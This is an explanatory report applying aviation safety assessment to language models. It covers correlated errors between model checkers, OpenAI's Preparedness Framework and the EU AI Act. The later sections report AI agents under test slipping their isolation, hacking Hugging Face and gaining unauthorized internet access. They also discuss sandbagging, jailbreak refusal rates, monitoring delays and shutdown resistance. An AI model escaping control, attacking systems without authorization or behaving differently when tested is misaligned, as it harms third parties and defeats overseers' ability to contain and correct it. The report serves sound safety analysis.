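Suppose an airline builds three applications on the same language model. This example uses aviation's classes even for applications that might run on the ground, where section 25.1309 does not apply.

| Role | Worst likely effect of a wrong output | Class | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting cabin notices about meals and connecting flights | A passenger goes to the wrong gate | No safety effect | E |
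| Summarizing maintenance records for mechanics | The summary omits a recurring fault, and the aircraft flies with a significantly smaller safety margin | Major | C |
| Advising pilots on an engine emergency | The pilots shut down the engine that still works | Catastrophic | A |

The last row has a precedent that did not involve AI. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the Kegworth crash of 8 January 1989, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier 737s, on which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed and shut it down. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

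The airline might argue for a less severe class because pilots would notice bad advice, but the FAA would expect it to verify that they would. At Kegworth, several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left engine, and the pilots still kept to their first diagnosis. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

The other two classes also depend on how the model is used. If the airline started using the model to draft notices about emergency exits, level E would no longer be justified. The summaries are in the major class on the assumption that mechanics still consult the full records before they sign off on important work. If mechanics came to rely on the summary alone, an omitted fault could have worse effects, and the level would rise even though the model had not changed.

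If all three applications ran on one shared copy of the model, that copy would need level A, even though one of the applications uses it to write about meals.

### Adding a checker

The airline's engineers could try to lower the level for the emergency role by adding a second program that reads the engine sensors and blocks any advice to shut down an engine that is running normally. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard. They think designers should place as little trust as possible in the AI and rely on simpler components that engineers fully understand.

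Wrong shutdown advice would now reach the pilots only if the model gave it and the checker failed to block it. The two form a functional failure set, and if they are independent, the engineers can put one at level A and the other at C, or both at B. Putting the checker at A and the model at C suits this design better, because there is no accepted way to meet level B with a language model. EASA's limits on machine learning may rule out even level C for the model. If they don't, level C would still require evidence that the airline might struggle to get for a model it bought.

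The lower level is also justified only for mistakes that the checker can catch. If the model could recommend a dangerous landing speed and nothing checked speeds, the model would still need level A. Each kind of dangerous advice therefore needs its own check. Some advice is hard to check with conventional software, such as which airport to choose when there is smoke on board, a sick passenger and a storm ahead.

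An engineer might then be tempted to have the application send the proposed advice back to the same language model with a different prompt, asking whether the advice is safe.

Suppose most of the model's training text about smoke in 737 cabins concerns earlier versions of the airplane. The model might then make the same mistake as the pilots at Kegworth and recommend shutting down the right engine. When the second prompt asks the model to check this advice, it draws on the same training text and may well approve. One error in the model is then enough for the wrong advice to reach the pilots, so the model is the only member of the set and needs level A, even though the design diagram shows it as two boxes.

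The second prompt may still catch occasional errors, since a model can answer differently when asked twice. That could make it worth having, but it wouldn't justify a lower level.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent (2026)* describes a similar failure of independence in ordinary software. Two procedures for checking a satellite catalogue imported the same table of constants, so no input could make them disagree about a satellite's status code. Someone found the errors only by consulting the definitions published with the original data.

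McDermid and colleagues raise this problem for a proposed kind of safety argument that relies on one AI system's assessment of another. They consider the argument prone to common-mode failure unless the assessing system is a different model with different training data. They doubt that using a different model is enough on its own, because two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations.

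### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that doubt directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One collection had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

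In the smaller group of models, pairs agreed on 60 percent of these questions, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger group, they agreed on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

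Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can attract any reader. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. They also measured how differently each pair wrote by compressing the two models' answers to unrelated questions together and seeing how much space this saved. The pairs that wrote most similarly averaged 0.167 on the agreement scale, and those that wrote most differently averaged 0.086. An engineer could use such a measurement to choose a better checker, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

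*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested something closer to a checker's task, which is to judge someone else's answer. The study gave models two answers to the same question, asked which was better, and compared their verdicts with reference labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each judged between 91 and 93 percent of 400 pairs correctly. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

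Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well one model could check another. Suppose each model is wrong 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong in 8 percent of the cases where the first was wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong in about 60 percent of them. A checker that is right 92 percent of the time overall would therefore miss more than half of the first model's mistakes.

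Using a checker from another company made little difference. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, reduced it to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. By the same arithmetic, such a checker would still miss a little under half of the leading model's mistakes and reject about a third of its correct answers.

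Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation. If a label is wrong, every model that judges the pair correctly appears to make the same error, and this matters more for models that make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found little effect, but they report this for their ten open-weight judges, which make far more mistakes. The figure of 0.56 is therefore less certain than the general finding that models' errors are correlated, which results from other tasks support. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

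Two programming studies suggest that a second model's failures may not be independent of the first's. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that when 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, the programs failed together far more often than independence predicted. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence, and many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

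Ron and colleagues still found that redundancy helped. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible trios had no failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

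A second language model can therefore make an application more reliable without being independent enough to justify a lower level. None of these studies involved in-flight emergencies, and the overlap on one task may not carry over to another. This makes it harder to claim that an untested pair of models is independent. A conventional checker with its own sensors is easier to defend as independent.

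### What the developer can hand over

The developer cannot set the level, but it can save its customers much of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give application builders access to their assurance evidence and ways to connect outside checks. They also want developers to extend "model cards", the short documents that many publish on a model's performance and intended uses, with safety arguments about whole systems. The table shows one possible way to divide the work, following EASA's approach to equipment that suppliers develop before they know which aircraft will use it.

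| The developer could supply | The deployer must still show |
| --- | --- |
| Error rates for each type of task, with the number of tests | The tests resemble what this application will receive |
| The conditions tested, such as languages, subjects and length of input | The application stays within those conditions or detects when it leaves them |
| Known failures and the circumstances that trigger them | What each failure would do here, and how severe that would be |
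| Sources of training data, and other models that make similar errors | Any checker is independent enough to count as a second member |
| Notice of every change to the model | Which of the earlier evidence still applies |

A model's error rate means little until the deployer works out what an error could lead to in each application. If a model gives wrong answers to 1 percent of questions about aircraft, an airline might accept that for notices about connecting flights. If pilots used the model during engine emergencies, the same rate could mean dangerous advice in one emergency out of a hundred. The error rate in emergencies might also be much higher, because the developer probably tested the model on well-formed questions, while a pilot in trouble may type three misspelled words.

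Deployers can make better use of known failures if the developer describes them in general terms. McDermid and colleagues suggest "deviation classes", broad ways in which a model can go wrong. One is distributional shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Deployers would ask what each class could mean in their own application. For a self-driving car trained in France, they might ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether a difference could put the car on an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and nobody has yet shown that different teams would find the same hazards with it.

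### Whether deployers can do their part

Many companies that build on a general-purpose model have never seen its training data and employ no safety engineers. Even specialists find these models hard to assess. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, report that their development can be more complex than established assurance methods were designed to handle. They pay particular attention to engineers who must integrate closed-source models. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that someone who trains a model for one purpose can reduce certain hazards by choosing the data carefully, which a buyer of a finished model cannot do.

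Regulators have a similar problem. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which would be responsible for the safety of a model that plans ships' voyages. They think such agencies have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with upstream safety.

A deployer can do some of the most valuable work without seeing inside the model, which answers part of the objection. The airline's engineers could build the engine checker without knowing anything about the model's weights. They could also give the model the same emergency several times, changing irrelevant details such as the flight number, and reject the advice if it varied. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a version of this test for bias, in which the application repeats a decision with a person's race or gender changed. Such tests would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

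The deployer also knows things that the developer doesn't. The airline can find out whether its mechanics still read the full records and how its pilots behave when an engine fails. A developer doing the whole assessment would have better access to the model but would know much less about the consequences of a mistake.

But local knowledge cannot replace information about the training data or advance notice of changes to the model. A large airline might obtain these by contract, but a small one probably could not. The small airline could then narrow the model's role, as an installer does with an inadequate receiver, for example by using the model only for cabin notices.

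This works in aviation because a regulator can refuse to approve an application when the evidence is missing. Where an application needs no approval before use, a deployer can skip the assessment, and a developer that relies on its customers to assess how severe a failure would be may never learn that they did not do so.

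## Hazards of a general-purpose model that do not depend on the application

The main difficulty with waiting for an application before deciding how much care a general-purpose model needs is that some people who get access to the model will look for the most harmful role it can fill. A deployer that skips the hazard assessment may only be careless, but someone who wants the model's help in shutting down a power grid will never do one, because the damage is the aim. In aviation, the people who choose a component's role want the aircraft to be safe, and a regulator checks their choice.

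The developer of a widely available model can expect someone to try the worst use, without knowing who or when. The possible harm depends largely on what the model can do. For example, a model that finds security flaws quickly is dangerous in any application where users can ask for them. The developer can estimate this danger before customers choose how to use the model. Waiting until after release may make the harm irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies if the developer publishes the model's weights.

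A general-purpose model can cause harm before any customer uses it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that thieves could steal a model during development, or the model could escape its developer's control. The paper gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates, which is risky because of its use. The underlying model may already be dangerous during training if it learns to deceive people or get around safety measures.

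Some of the most severe hazards therefore have to be assessed before a deployer chooses an application. The level assigned to the model's ordinary mistakes still depends on who acts on them.

### Harm from models under test

A brake computer on a test bench cannot steer an aircraft off the runway, and Section 25.1309 accordingly covers only installed equipment. On the ground, the FAA applies the section only while the airplane is in service, which excludes storage and time in the maintenance shop.

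In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* outlines the incident. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

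OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release, because OpenAI had to remove those safeguards to run the test.

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosures.

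The number of such incidents is in dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That figure is one side's allegation in a lawsuit. ITPro also mentions a breach of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after July. Even the incidents that OpenAI acknowledges refute the assumption that a model does no harm before someone installs it.

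### Whether a test environment is an application

A safety engineer could reply that the models in these incidents were already installed, with tasks, tools, computers and a network that OpenAI had chosen. On this view, each test was an application deployed by OpenAI and needed its own hazard assessment. Aviation also regulates testing, and in the United States pilots may flight-test an aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

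A functional hazard assessment (FHA) works quite well for a test environment, one of whose functions is to keep the model inside it. Complete loss of that function might let the model reach any computer on the internet, while partial loss might let it send queries to a single outside service. Either would be worse without a warning, because the staff would not know to stop the test. The severity also depends on what the model could do once outside, so the same environment may be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next.

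OpenAI has moved toward this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each stage has its own protections, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), so the company cuts the training computers off from the internet.

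OpenAI also decided after the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone was not enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's new monitoring. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of output, and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

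Those targets would allow up to an hour between detecting a problem and pausing the model, which is a long time for software that can issue commands every few seconds. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since added a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automated system must still give that order.

Treating the test as an application therefore preserves much of the aviation method, but it makes independence harder to show. Suppose harm occurs only if the model tries to escape and its isolation fails. These events are not independent if the model can cause the isolation to fail. Aircraft components do not pose this problem, because a faulty brake computer does not search its backup for weaknesses. Adding a monitor helps only against models that cannot defeat the monitor in the same way as the isolation.

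The developer also needs to know what a model can do before deciding how strong the test environment must be, but has to test the model to find out. Test pilots face a similar problem and approach an airplane's limits in small steps. After July, OpenAI similarly kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller ones to check the model's behavior and the safeguards.

After releasing a model, the developer no longer chooses its tasks or tools. The developer can still treat the release as an application, but then needs a way to decide which of the many possible uses to prepare for.

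### From threat scenario to required safeguards

Several developers already have procedures for handling hazards that do not depend on the application. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares these procedures in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Shared elements include a schedule for testing, an intention not to underestimate what models can do, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready.

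OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) derives capability thresholds from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI describes how a model could contribute to such harm, then works out what the model would have to be able to do. Those abilities define the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it requires safeguards.

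OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development too, and must halt development if it has not yet specified adequate ones.

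The table compares the Critical level for cyberattacks with the FHA for slowing an aircraft on the ground.

| Step | Slowing the aircraft | Critical cyber level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the analysis | A function | A capability, finding and exploiting security flaws |
| What goes wrong | The aircraft cannot slow down on landing, and the pilots have no warning | An attacker uses the capability, or the model uses it without authorization |
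| Possible effect | The aircraft leaves the runway at high speed | Someone or something hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Severe harm, as defined above |
| What brings in the requirement | An error in the component could cause the failure condition | The model can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
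| Requirement | No single failure may cause it, at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and level A before any reduction | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, from development onward |

The two columns list different kinds of failure. An FHA deals mostly with functions that fail. A model that helps an attacker break into a power station may be doing what the user asked, and doing it well. In that case the safeguards around the model have failed, so the required rigor applies mainly to them.

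### The first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical cyber level. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after further tests. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also found a way to take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

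To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automatic checks, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other route was unauthorized action by the model itself. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and placed decoy targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

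The decoy tests are relevant evidence because they recreate a situation in which models had caused harm. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate of attempts is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent tests with no attempts, and the result applies only to similar situations. A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's framework covers a related danger, sandbagging, in which a model performs significantly differently in tests than in real conditions. Where sandbagging is possible, OpenAI plans to find a better way to test the model or assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities.

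### Choosing which harms to examine

A team doing an FHA tries to list every function. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It selects areas by five criteria:

- There is a plausible route to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm was not already possible with the tools available in about 2021.
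- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The criteria keep the work manageable, but they may exclude a danger only because nobody can measure it yet. OpenAI keeps a second list of areas to study, including nuclear threats and models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, but has not set High or Critical thresholds for these areas.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses how to choose such hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible to consider the worst cases when a model's uses are unknown, but complain that the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 do not explain how these cases were chosen. Nuclear engineers work with "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and must justify why these are the worst events a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach could help with AI,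 but doubt it would be easy to list enough events to cover it.

They also want developers to examine ordinary uses in detail, because a minor harm may become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher. An error that killed 200 people would be catastrophic in aviation but would not by itself meet that threshold. This limits what the framework covers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignores lesser harms, which the company states are covered by other parts of its safety work.

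### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but it gives no probability or other figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is enough.

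The aviation limit began as a rough estimate, so a number for AI could also be useful without being precise. But the British authority could start from a known accident rate, and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard tolerable risk as a social and political question, which Britain examined for nuclear power through a public inquiry.

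For now, the developer mostly decides which safeguards a model needs. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An aircraft manufacturer proposes the severity classes for its own airplane, but it needs the regulator's agreement before it can sell the airplane. The 737 MAX showed that this agreement provides little protection when the regulator sees only a summary.

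In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from within. Critics found their access too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organizations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

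Access to informal records could matter a great deal. An assessor who saw only Boeing's formal documents might have missed its assumptions about pilots.

OpenAI accepts that its evidence falls short of aviation's. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new and complex behavior appears at each level of capability.

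### Deliberate misuse

The FAA asks applicants to consider external events such as lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Aviation has separate standards for information security, including DO-326 and DO-356. The FAA lists them as related documents in AC 25.1309-1B, but the system safety assessment includes no probability of an attack.

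Misuse should be assessed separately from accidents such as cargo fires. An engineer can estimate how often cargo fires occur because their frequency does not depend on how well the airplane's extinguishers work. Attackers look for weak targets, so their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do when a new weakness appears. A model developer therefore cannot take credit for the rarity of misuse in the way that an applicant for aircraft certification can for the rarity of fires.

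Averages are also less informative when someone chooses the inputs. Suppose each jailbreak attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past its refusals. A person who tried 20 times would then have this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from each failure and share a method that works, and OpenAI can restrict an account that keeps trying. OpenAI's other checks may also stop a request that the model accepts. The calculation therefore doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed, but it shows why a refusal rate cannot be used as a failure rate.

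Bloomfield and Rushby define safety as the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security as the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Misuse of a model involves both, since the attacker manipulates the model to harm someone else. They suggest describing "design basis threats", the attackers that a system must withstand. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons includes part of such a description, since it concerns help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The Critical level includes help to an expert. The attacker's skill affects the result much as the flight phase does in an FHA.

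The safeguards have a definite function, so a team could still examine them with an FHA. The team could ask what happens if the refusals stop working altogether, work only in some languages, or block a hospital's own security staff. OpenAI expects some errors of the last kind and warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work.

### The two bases of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. It imposes one set of duties on high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their intended use, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure, and another on general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their use.

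Under Article 51, a model belongs to the second group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes such capabilities when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would pass that threshold in less than 12 days. The amount of computing only identifies models that need a closer look, and doesn't measure what a model can do or what harm could follow. The Commission can also consider test results, autonomy and the number of business users.

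Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider has these duties even if every customer uses the model only for harmless tasks.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | Intended use | Capability, with computing as a presumption |
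| Nearest aviation counterpart | A level derived from the component's role | None in section 25.1309 |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2025 |
| Position in December 2026 | Not yet in force | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The EU has postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. So for at least another year, the EU will be enforcing duties based on capability while most duties based on high-risk use have yet to begin.

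The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents such providers. These requests show that enforcement has started, but not whether it will change what developers do.

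A newer part of the Act combines the two bases. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the rule if producing such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the safeguards are inadequate. The ability to produce them is not enough on its own. The second test resembles a capability threshold, because the provider's duty depends on what the system can readily do, even if nobody intended that use.

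### Proposals for shared thresholds

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on capability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, adds that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. They argued that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

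One weakness of the present frameworks is that each developer sets its own limits. Common limits would address this. They would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, which OpenAI says it faced when it paused training without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

The proposed measurement is less convincing. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It is not derived from any particular threat, so like the EU's computing figure, it could help a regulator decide when to look more closely at a model but not which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, and outsiders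 cannot verify them. Before adopting the measure, a regulator would need a common set of texts and its own way to run the test.
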